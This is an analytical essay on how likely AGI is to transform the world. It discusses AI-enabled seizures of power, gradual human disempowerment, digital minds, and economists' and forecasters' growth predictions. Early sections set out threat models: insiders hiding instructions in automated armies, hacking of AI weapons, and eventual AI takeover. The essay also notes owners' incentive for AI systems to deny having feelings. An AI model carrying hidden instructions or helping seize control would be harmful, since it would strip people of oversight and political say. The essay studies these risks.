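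### Could a small group rule without soldiers or officials?

Even a dictator depends on officers to pass on orders, soldiers to obey them, and clerks to collect taxes. If enough of them refuse, the regime falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that automated armies and bureaucracies could end this dependence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways people might use AI to seize power. An elected leader could turn an automated army on political opponents. People at the company that built the army could hide instructions in its software, or a foreign power could hack it and take control of it and its weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of a human seizure of power to come earlier than the risk of AI taking over by itself, because AI has an easier task when it helps people who already have some power.

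Surveillance and autonomous weapons, the examples in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, would make such a regime harder to overthrow. An AI system could read everyone's messages and watch every camera, which no secret police has had the staff to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion drones the size of a large beetle would take up 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of one large aircraft hangar. Somebody would still have to make the drones, power them and guide them to their targets.

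Most seizures of power would still be far too small to count. The Soviet Union ruled more than 200 million people for about seventy years and then collapsed, and few people would rank its rise with industrialisation. To match industrialisation, a seizure of power would have to last and to cover several great powers, or one that could dominate the rest. AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers would help a regime last, but they would do much less to extend its reach. A country could outgrow all its rivals during an economic boom, but under the third condition there is no boom, and rivals with nuclear weapons could defend themselves. Several lasting autocracies side by side therefore seem more likely in these worlds than a single world ruler.

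### Could people lose their influence without anyone seizing it?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. About 60 percent of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, so firms need workers to make things and customers with wages to buy them. If machines replaced the workers, firms would no longer need people's labour, and unless somebody redistributed income, people would have much less to spend. Firms would then have much less reason to care what people want.

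The same would happen to governments. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government to those of countries that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to listen to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its cities with machines would lose little by ignoring its citizens. In culture, AI systems could write most of what people read and become an audience themselves, so ideas could spread even if they harmed the people who held them.

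Competition pushes firms and states to hand over authority to AI, so this can happen without anyone planning it. Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. For example, state support gives people who no longer earn wages money to spend, but it also makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

A large shift of this kind could happen without showing up in the growth rate. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year for fifty years while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 10 percent. Output rises about 4.4-fold, but total wages fall by 27 percent. People who own no capital come to depend on the goodwill of others, even though growth never comes near 20 percent a year.

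Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable but have little say in what happens, from a harsher one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They expect substantial growth in the milder case. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption makes the scenarios harder to fit into a world of ordinary growth, since whatever held growth back might also keep people necessary.

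The weakest step is probably the claim that voters wouldn't stop the process while they still could. Pensioners contribute little labour, yet they are among the best-protected groups in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whose cooperation the state still needs, and nobody has seen a democracy in which the state needs hardly anyone.

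### Would large numbers of digital minds count?

Some AI systems might be conscious, or matter morally for some other reason. If so, AGI could change who makes up most of the world's population. If computing capacity kept growing at the pace Trammell and Korinek report, and software became as efficient as the brain, digital minds could outnumber people by about 2034. World output might not boom before then, because human work could still limit the rest of the economy.

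MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to face conflicting pressures, because customers will want assistants and companions that appear to have feelings, while owners will benefit from systems that deny having feelings or say they enjoy serving. Deciding which legal rights to give AI systems would also be hard. If every copy of a system had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win elections, but if AI systems had no rights, people might treat them as they treat farmed chickens, of which they slaughter over 70 billion a year.

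Anyone who gives much weight to animal suffering will regard factory farming as one of the largest changes of the twentieth century, though it barely shows in growth figures. Other people consider it a minor change in how food is made. Opinions about digital minds would probably divide in the same way, and nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. The creation of digital minds could therefore be the largest change of all or amount to nothing, and no economic or political evidence would settle which.

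### How much of this do the first two conditions already count?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a longer list of what they call grand challenges, which also includes new weapons, AI-driven persuasion and the settlement of space. We can't use it directly as a list of candidates for the third condition, because a development counts as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Their examples include a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1 percent of all resources.

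Many of the changes on the list would come with rapid growth or after a catastrophe. The chain already includes those cases, so only the remaining ones can add to the third estimate.

| Change | Could it come with ordinary growth? | Would the catastrophe estimate already cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| States agree to lock in a political order | Yes, and the agreement might hold growth down | Only if the result is terrible |
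| A small group seizes lasting power | Yes, by automating existing forces | Perhaps, if most people lose all say for good |
| People gradually lose influence | Possibly, though its proponents expect growth | Yes, if the loss is permanent |
| Digital minds outnumber people | Yes, if computing stays a small part of the economy | Usually not |
| One country claims most resources in space | Unlikely | No |

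Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, even if people remain comfortable. Anyone who included it in the first estimate would count it twice by adding it here.

Counting only worlds with neither a catastrophe nor a boom can change the numbers a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks a small group would seize lasting power in 15 of every 100 worlds with AGI. If 5 of those 15 worlds also have a catastrophe and another 7 have a boom, 3 have neither. In the forum post's estimates, 63 of the 100 worlds have neither, so a seizure of power adds 3/63, or about 5 percent, to the third estimate instead of 15 percent.

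However, biology, weapons and surveillance could advance by a century in a decade without the growth condition being met. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that this would be enough to cause most of the challenges they describe, even before robots rapidly expand industry. They estimate that technology raised incomes by about 1 percent a year over the past century. A century at that rate multiplies income by 2.7, and fitting that increase into ten years takes growth of about 10.5 percent a year, which is half the forum post's threshold. Slow adoption would lower the figure further.

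The likelihood of the third route also depends on why growth stayed ordinary. If AGI turned out weak or unreliable, it would also be a poor tool for a coup, and the estimate should be low. If physical work limited growth, AGI could still run surveillance, propaganda and government offices. If governments prevented a boom by keeping AGI to themselves, a lasting concentration of power would become more likely. For weak AGI, the most natural explanation is the first, that the technology wasn't capable or reliable enough. HLMI is by definition neither weak nor limited to desk work, so ordinary growth would more often mean that someone was deliberately restricting its use.

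### What if influence comes before growth?

One commenter on the forum post thought AI systems might gain control over the future before any boom. This could happen even if people used AI mainly to advise governments and kept it out of the rest of the economy.

This has some support from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think humans could seize power early. A government needs far fewer machines to control a capital city than to double the world's output.

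But the order of events matters less to the chain than the commenter's argument suggests, because the forum post sets no deadline for growth. If an AI-backed regime takes control in 2040 and the economy booms from 2055, that world counts under the growth route. If misaligned machines take control, it counts under the catastrophe route. Influence that comes before growth raises the third estimate only if the boom never comes, perhaps because those in charge don't want one. Some rulers would have good reason to prevent growth, since it creates new fortunes and new weapons that threaten them. A forecaster who looks only twenty years ahead should give the argument more weight, since many of the later booms would fall outside that period.

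### What does "unforeseen" add?

The forum post's third condition covers "unforeseen" changes, though people have foreseen every candidate so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, which might be most of them, and that new ideas are even harder to predict than new machines. They doubt that someone trying hard in 1925 to predict the next century would have come close to many of its main developments.

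The effects of printing could have been forecast only in part. Around 1460, a well-informed observer could have predicted that books would become much cheaper, that more people would learn to read, and that the Church would find it harder to suppress a text. The Hussites' religious revolt had shaken Bohemia a few decades earlier with hand-copied books, so the observer might even have guessed that printing would help the next such movement. But nobody could have predicted that a German friar would start it in 1517, or that much of northern Europe would leave the Roman Church.

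The fall in birth rates would have been harder to predict because it contradicted the best theory of the time. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow until it presses on the food supply. On that view, richer countries should have filled up with people, but their birth rates eventually fell instead. A careful forecaster in 1800 could have noticed that births were already falling in France and warned that the rule might not hold everywhere, but predicting that it would fail across the industrial world would have been a wild guess.

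In both cases a forecaster could have named a mechanism or a crack in the usual theory, and given some probability to a large change without knowing what form it would take. The forum post's third estimate does much the same for AGI. (Choosing the number for such a catch-all is a separate problem.)

Neither change was as large as the Industrial Revolution by itself, however. World income per person hardly changed in the three centuries after Gutenberg, and birth rates fell partly because of industrialisation. Farming and industry, the two transitions that serve as the standard, both greatly increased what the world could produce. History therefore includes many changes that nobody foresaw, but no clear case of one that matched industrialisation without altering the growth of total output.

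That is a good reason to keep the estimate for unforeseen changes small. It is weaker evidence about foreseeable ones, because rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, and no earlier technology could have replaced them all. Weak AGI couldn't replace them all either, so 10 percent for everything in the third condition looks high. For HLMI, 10 percent may well be too low, mainly because the governments most able to prevent a boom would also be well placed to make their own power permanent.

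## What do experts and forecasters say when told to assume very capable AI?

How much AGI would change the world depends on robots, bottlenecks, laws and habits, and people disagree about how much each matters. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters to assume very capable AI and predict what would follow. Their predictions vary widely. The typical economist expects that the American economy would grow by 3.5 percent a year, while users of one forecasting website think it more likely than not that the world economy would grow by 30 percent in a single year.

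### What growth do economists expect?

The most detailed study is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at companies that develop or apply leading models, and the rest worked at think tanks and research institutions. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

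Participants first forecast the American economy without assuming anything about AI, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance software engineer and paralegal, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people can. This is more than middle AGI, because it includes physical work, but less than HLMI, because it covers most tasks, not all. Participants were reminded that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that rules or habits might delay its use.

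On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The table shows median forecasts of average annual U.S. growth for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | No assumption about AI | Rapid AI progress | 10th to 90th percentile, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
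| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

When the economists assume rapid AI progress, their forecasts imply an American economy about 25 percent larger in 2050 than when they don't. The gain would be large, but the country's economy grew by about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, so this would hardly be a new kind of economy.

A forecaster can report a low median and still see a substantial chance of a boom. Someone who saw a 30 percent chance of 25 percent growth and a 70 percent chance of 3 percent growth would report a median of 3 percent and a 90th percentile of 25 percent. But the typical economist's 90th percentile was 7 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the participants' full ranges for rapid progress, the chance of growth above 10 percent in 2045 to 2049 was about 5 percent among economists and 10 percent among AI experts. Those figures may be a little low, because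 the method fits a bell curve to each person's answers, and a bell curve gives little probability to enormous booms.

The economists' view therefore implies a growth estimate of a few percent in the three-condition chain, rather than the forum post's 30 percent. Using 3 percent and leaving the other two estimates unchanged lowers P(TAI | AGI) from 43 to about 21 percent.

### How good are their reasons?

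Economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars, climate change, ageing populations and falling immigration. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the study, adds in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Some thought unrest, or many people leaving work, might even reduce output.

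The participants who expected the most growth based their forecasts on scientific breakthroughs. A few of them thought American GDP might stop being a useful measure, since nobody knows whether it would include economic activity in space or whether the United States would still exist.

Some of the economists' reasons are weak if AI is as capable as they were told to assume. An ageing population slows growth by reducing the number of workers, but this matters much less if robots can do most jobs. Slow adoption and slow construction are better reasons because they apply even when the machines exist.

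If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. They also expect generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours and AI to use 15 percent of the country's electricity. In the models that produce a boom, by contrast, machine workers multiply until human labour hardly limits output. The economists' growth forecasts are consistent with their other forecasts, but together they assume that twenty years after such machines arrive, people still haven't built or used them on anything like that scale.

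Two things may also have lowered the forecasts. The forecasting page prominently displayed charts of past growth, and Karger and colleagues think participants may have stuck too closely to them. Participants who departed from the wording of the rapid scenario mostly imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, so some of the forecasts describe a world nearer to middle AGI.

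More recent forecasts are somewhat higher. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters every month, with a sample of the public for comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's answers from June and July 2026. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent or more. Emerging and developing economies would grow by close to 6 percent, about as fast as in the 2000s. One reason their growth would not be higher is that robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

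The same experts expect American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. That ten-year difference is much smaller than the roughly 36 years that world life expectancy has gained since industrialisation. The experts also think rapid progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 10 percent chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 2 percent if it is slow.

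### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, the economist who compiled the collection of growth forecasts, believes people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues quote him in order to dispute this, but his collection gives good grounds for it. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but he assumes it affects only 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year, but they assume machines can do everything within twenty years. As Cunningham presents them, the two forecasts could both be right, because they are based on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

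Karger and colleagues tested the idea by giving everyone the same descriptions of AI. They split the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into parts. If Y is growth and S is the AI scenario:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario. The second is the spread that arises because average growth differs from one scenario to another. Each term then splits again, into the uncertainty that individual economists feel and the disagreement between them. These are the shares of the total:

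| Part of the spread in economists' forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An invented example shows why the last line can be so small. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, but both think it would add 1 percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 points. If both instead give it a 14 percent chance, but one expects 3 percent growth under rapid progress and the other expects 10 percent, their overall forecasts differ by about 1 point.

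Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will come. In forecasts for 2045 to 2049, disagreement within scenarios is about 65 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen.

The ratio exaggerates how clear the result is. Economists gave the slow and moderate scenarios a combined chance of 86 percent, and the calculation weights them accordingly. Some of the 19.4 percent must therefore be ordinary disagreement about matters such as immigration and public debt. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may imagine AI that only just meets the description while another imagines something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it had little effect, because the written explanations described broadly similar AI.

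Even so, the main finding looks right for economists. Respondents to the February 2026 round of LEAP gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants did, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same. Cunningham could still be right about published forecasts, because each forecaster chooses what kind of AI to assume. P(TAI | AGI) takes the AI as given, so the relevant disagreement is the one that remains when everyone assumes the same AI.

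### AI researchers and Metaculus users expect far more

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers published in a journal in 2025, used the demanding HLMI definition. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that global technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median estimate was 20 percent within two years of HLMI's arrival and 80 percent within thirty.

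This can be converted into economic growth using total factor productivity (TFP), the usual stand-in for technology, which has lately grown by about 1 percent a year in the United States. Ten times that is 10 percent. In a simple model of the economy with a capital exponent of 0.35, output per person eventually grows 1/0.65 times as fast as TFP, or about 15 percent a year. That is below the forum post's threshold, but twenty years of it would multiply income per person sixteenfold, which most people would call a transformation.

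Karger and colleagues also asked about total factor productivity (TFP), which allows a rough comparison with the AI researchers' forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2045 to 2049, about two and a half times the current rate. The AI researchers think a tenfold increase in the rate of technological progress is very likely within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence.

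The researchers' 80 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. "Technological progress" has no agreed unit, and AI researchers may think of test scores or scientific papers, which could improve or multiply tenfold without raising economic output much. Knowing how AI works also doesn't give them special insight into how fast companies build factories. And in the earlier survey, the same kind of respondents gave dates many decades apart for two nearly identical descriptions of full automation. Still, the answer does show that AI researchers in general, not only the enthusiasts, expect HLMI to change the pace of technology eventually. Their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5 percent.

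Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts and build up a record, has come closest to asking directly about explosive growth after AGI. Its question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is whether world output will grow by at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 174 people was a 58 percent chance.

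This Metaculus question sets the right condition and counts time from the AI's arrival, which is better than using a fixed date. But a single year of exceptional growth is enough for a yes, even if that growth is a recovery from a disaster. If a war cut world output by 30 percent, recovering within a year would require growth of 43 percent. The forecasters also chose to take part, and many presumably came to the site because AI interests them. Metaculus may not settle the question until 2100, so few of them can expect to benefit from being right.

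### What follows if AI progress suddenly speeds up?

In a small 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a different condition. They asked 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning that AI would improve as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. They measured improvement by "effective compute", the extra computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model.

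The experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. The organisers then told both groups to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' to 18 percent, which removed most of their disagreement about the pace of progress.

The disagreement about consequences did not. Participants considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent for every event. When they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by similar factors, so the gap stayed open. (If both groups doubled theirs, 18 percent would become 36 while 0.5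 became 1, and the gap in percentage points would be twice as wide.)

According to the written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether such an acceleration meant AGI. They thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such extreme events.

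This fits what Karger and colleagues found among economists, who disagreed about the AI's effects even when they agreed about the AI itself. But the sample was just eight experts, only one of whom had a doctorate in computer science. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and fifth, so one person can move it a long way. METR treats the results as suggestive. The events are also poor substitutes for a transformation. A doubling of energy use in one year would be far more extreme than 30 percent economic growth, while a COVID-sized disaster would be much too small to count as one.

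### Could AI transform the world before anyone agrees it is AGI?

LEAP participants also rated how important AI will be compared with past technologies, using a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at Level 7, electricity at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. Electricity was a smaller transformation than the Industrial Revolution, so only Levels 9 and 10 clearly meet the standard for transformative AI.

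In April and May 2026, experts gave AI an average 24 percent chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance of reaching Level 10, for a total 35 percent chance of a transformation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters put the total at 31.5 percent. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

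The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at no less than 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20 percent chance by 2039.

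So the experts appear to give a 35 percent chance of a transformation by 2040 but only a 20 percent chance of agreed AGI by about the same date. Even if AGI always brought a transformation at once, the other 15 percentage points would have to come from scenarios without agreed AGI. Those scenarios have a combined probability of 80 percent, so AI would bring a transformation in about 19 percent of them.

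That could well happen, because the narrower kind of transformative system Karnofsky had in mind would not meet this definition of AGI, and a panel of experts might take years to agree that a system had met it.

But the 35 percent comes from means and the 20 percent from medians, and that difference alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose five panelists put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 5, 10, 20, 60 and 80 percent, and each thinks a transformation will come exactly when AGI does. Their median chance of AGI is 20 percent and their mean chance of a transformation is 35 percent, even though none of them expects a transformation without AGI. Multiplying two medians adds another error, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Settling the matter would require each panelist's answers to both questions.

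Even taken at face value, the two figures don't determine P(TAI | AGI). If it were 100 percent, the chance of transformative AI without agreed AGI would be 19 percent. If it were 43 percent, as in the forum post, that chance would have to be 33 percent, and AGI would make surprisingly little difference to whether AI transforms the world. Anyone who accepts the panel's numbers and thinks AGI matters a great deal should therefore put P(TAI | AGI) well above 43 percent.

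### Why are the answers so far apart?

To compare the studies, it helps to express each as the chance of some large change. The first two rows use the 90th percentiles.

| Source | AI to assume | What would have to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | The US grows by over 7% a year, on average, in 2045–49 | 10% |
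| LEAP experts, summer 2026 | Rapid progress by 2030, described in much the same way | Advanced economies grow by 10% or more in 2050 | 10% |
| Metaculus users | Human-level AI at any date | World output grows by 30% or more in any one of 15 years | 58% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI at any date | Technology improves about ten times faster within 30 years | 80% |

The time limits explain less than one might expect. If AI that satisfied the rapid scenario in 2030 also counted as human-level, the 15 years in the Metaculus question would end in 2045. A person who gave 58 percent to a year of 30 percent growth before then, and only 10 percent to growth above 7 percent just afterwards, would have to believe that nearly every boom ends by 2045. That is possible, since land or energy might run short, but the economists mostly expected no boom and gave hardly any sign of expecting one that fades.

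Differences in the assumed AI probably explain more of the gap. The rapid scenario leaves some tasks to people, so an economist who thinks about weak links as Jones and Tonetti do could, without contradiction, forecast 3.5 percent growth in that scenario and explosive growth after HLMI. Karger and colleagues didn't ask about HLMI, so nobody knows how many of their economists would make both forecasts.

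How the organisers recruited people also matters. On the same question, Karger and colleagues' AI experts expected 1.8 percentage points more growth than the economists, a smaller difference than that between many of the economists themselves. METR's eight experts differed from its superforecasters by a factor of more than 36. Karger and colleagues chose industry staff at random within each institution, while METR invited people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, some of whom must have thought hard about extreme scenarios for years. That experience may make them better informed, or it may be a sign that they already believed in those scenarios when they started.

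The wording of a question can change the answers even within one group. LEAP experts give AI a 35 percent chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040, without assuming rapid progress. Yet even when they assume rapid progress, the median expert sees only a one-in-ten chance of 10 percent economic growth in rich countries in 2050. A few may think the transformation won't appear in GDP. More probably, people find it much easier to say that AI could be as important as farming than to forecast 20 percent growth next to a chart on which growth has never passed 6 percent.

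The economists' study deserves the most weight for AI that does most jobs but leaves some essential ones to people, because its participants spent hours on a clearly described case and gave full ranges. It is a much poorer guide to HLMI. Only two surveys come close to the HLMI case. One describes the outcome vaguely and the other relies on volunteer forecasters, so they support a high estimate but not a precise one.

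### Forecasters' record on AI so far

Some forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 can now be checked, and most were too cautious about progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

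Some forecasts were wrong by a wide margin. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first report, experts put the chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040 at 60 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, that its AI agents had found. On a test of software tasks, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage jobs of about three and a half hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

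Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd did better than most but still badly underestimated progress in mathematics, giving a 7 percent chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2027. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

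The best-known aggressive forecast, a detailed 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, was too fast. It has AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they revised in July to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, and the similar figure of 70 to 90 percent cited by Todd comes from the same group.

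These misses may be less independent than they appear. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one, and Todd says this is a big reason they underestimated progress. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, their misses share a cause, and ten of them provide little more evidence than one.

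More importantly, almost none of this record concerns AI's effect on the economy. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania distinguishes predicting that AI will improve very fast, which has proved correct, from predicting that it will transform the world. He asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but that is little evidence about the longer run.

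Past underestimates of AI progress are mainly a reason to expect AGI sooner. They raise P(AGI) for any given date but don't change P(TAI | AGI) unless the same way of thinking distorts both, which it may to some extent. Todd gave too much weight to AI's older, slower trend, and economists who expect growth to stay near its old trend under rapid AI progress reason similarly. But the economists' trend is much better established, since it has held for 150 years, while the slower AI trend had lasted only a few years when it broke. The past underestimates are therefore a fair reason to allow for growth above 7 percent in the economists' upper range, but a much weaker reason to change their median.

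## How should the conditional probabilities be set?

Each of the forum post's estimates, for growth and for other changes, assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. People easily forget such conditions after writing them down and judge each estimate against today's world.

To condition fully, a forecaster has to make each estimate assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For the growth estimate, that means assuming AGI has existed for some years without causing a disaster, and asking why it hasn't. Perhaps the machines were too weak to do much harm. Perhaps developers learned to control them, so firms can use them widely and growth should be faster. Or governments may have tightly restricted their use, which would slow growth. The estimate should average over these explanations, weighted by how likely each one is given that no disaster happened.

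### What goes wrong when people judge each condition separately?

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be weak or strong, and has these (invented) estimates:

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Extraordinary growth, if no catastrophe | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Other trajectory change, if neither | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |

With weak AGI, the chance of no transformation is 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 83.8 percent. With strong AGI, it is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 9.6 percent. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is the average, about 47 percent.

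A forecaster who never separated the two cases might use the last column instead, which gives 0.89 × 0.55 × 0.775, or about 38 percent. P(TAI | AGI) would then be 62 percent, although the forecaster's own beliefs imply 53 percent.

Following 1,000 possible worlds through the chain shows where the error comes from:

| Worlds that remain | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Share with weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
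| At the start | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| After removing catastrophes | 490 | 400 | 55% |
| After also removing booms | 441 | 80 | 85% |
| After also removing other changes | 419 | 48 | 90% |

Strong AGI usually causes a catastrophe or a boom, so a world that has had neither probably has weak AGI, which seldom helps anyone seize a country. Of the 890 worlds without a catastrophe, 521 also have no extraordinary growth, so the correct chance of no extraordinary growth is 58.5 percent instead of the averaged 55. Of those 521 worlds, 467 have no other change either, so the correct chance of no other change is 89.6 percent instead of 77.5.

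The third estimate therefore falls to about 10 percent, close to the forum post's figure, even though this forecaster gives other changes a 40 percent chance under strong AGI. Someone can put the third estimate that low and still think strong AGI would quite likely upend politics.

Correlation can also make the shortcut's answer too low. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, there is no catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of a boom. If it is hard, there is a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and even without one the chance of a boom is only 20 percent because firms don't trust the machines. Leaving other changes aside, the chance of a transformation is 80 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second. The average is 66 percent, but the shortcut of multiplying the averaged terms gives 60 percent.

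Both effects are probably real. Nobody has measured either, but the one from differences in strength looks larger, given how far apart the definitions of AGI are.

### Do long chains of steps give answers that are too low?

Forecasters have argued about this most over a much longer chain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They wrote it for a contest that Open Philanthropy held, and listed ten things that would all have to happen:

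| Step | Chance, given the other steps it depends on |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the equivalent of one worker costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
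| Problems that AI itself causes don't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

Few of these probabilities look extreme, and most readers would probably accept several of them, but their product is only 0.4 percent.

Critics quickly brought up the "multiple-stage fallacy", Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for this style of argument. *Multiple stage fallacy* explains the idea mainly through a forecast from August 2015. The statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at best a 50 percent chance of passing each, and concluded that his chance of winning was about 2 percent. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers still implied only a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

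Yudkowsky blames three habits for making multi-stage estimates too low. People don't update enough when they only imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, as Trump got around a contested convention by winning enough delegates beforehand. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. To reach 90 percent with ten stages, a forecaster has to give each one about 99 percent on average, which feels overconfident even when it's right.

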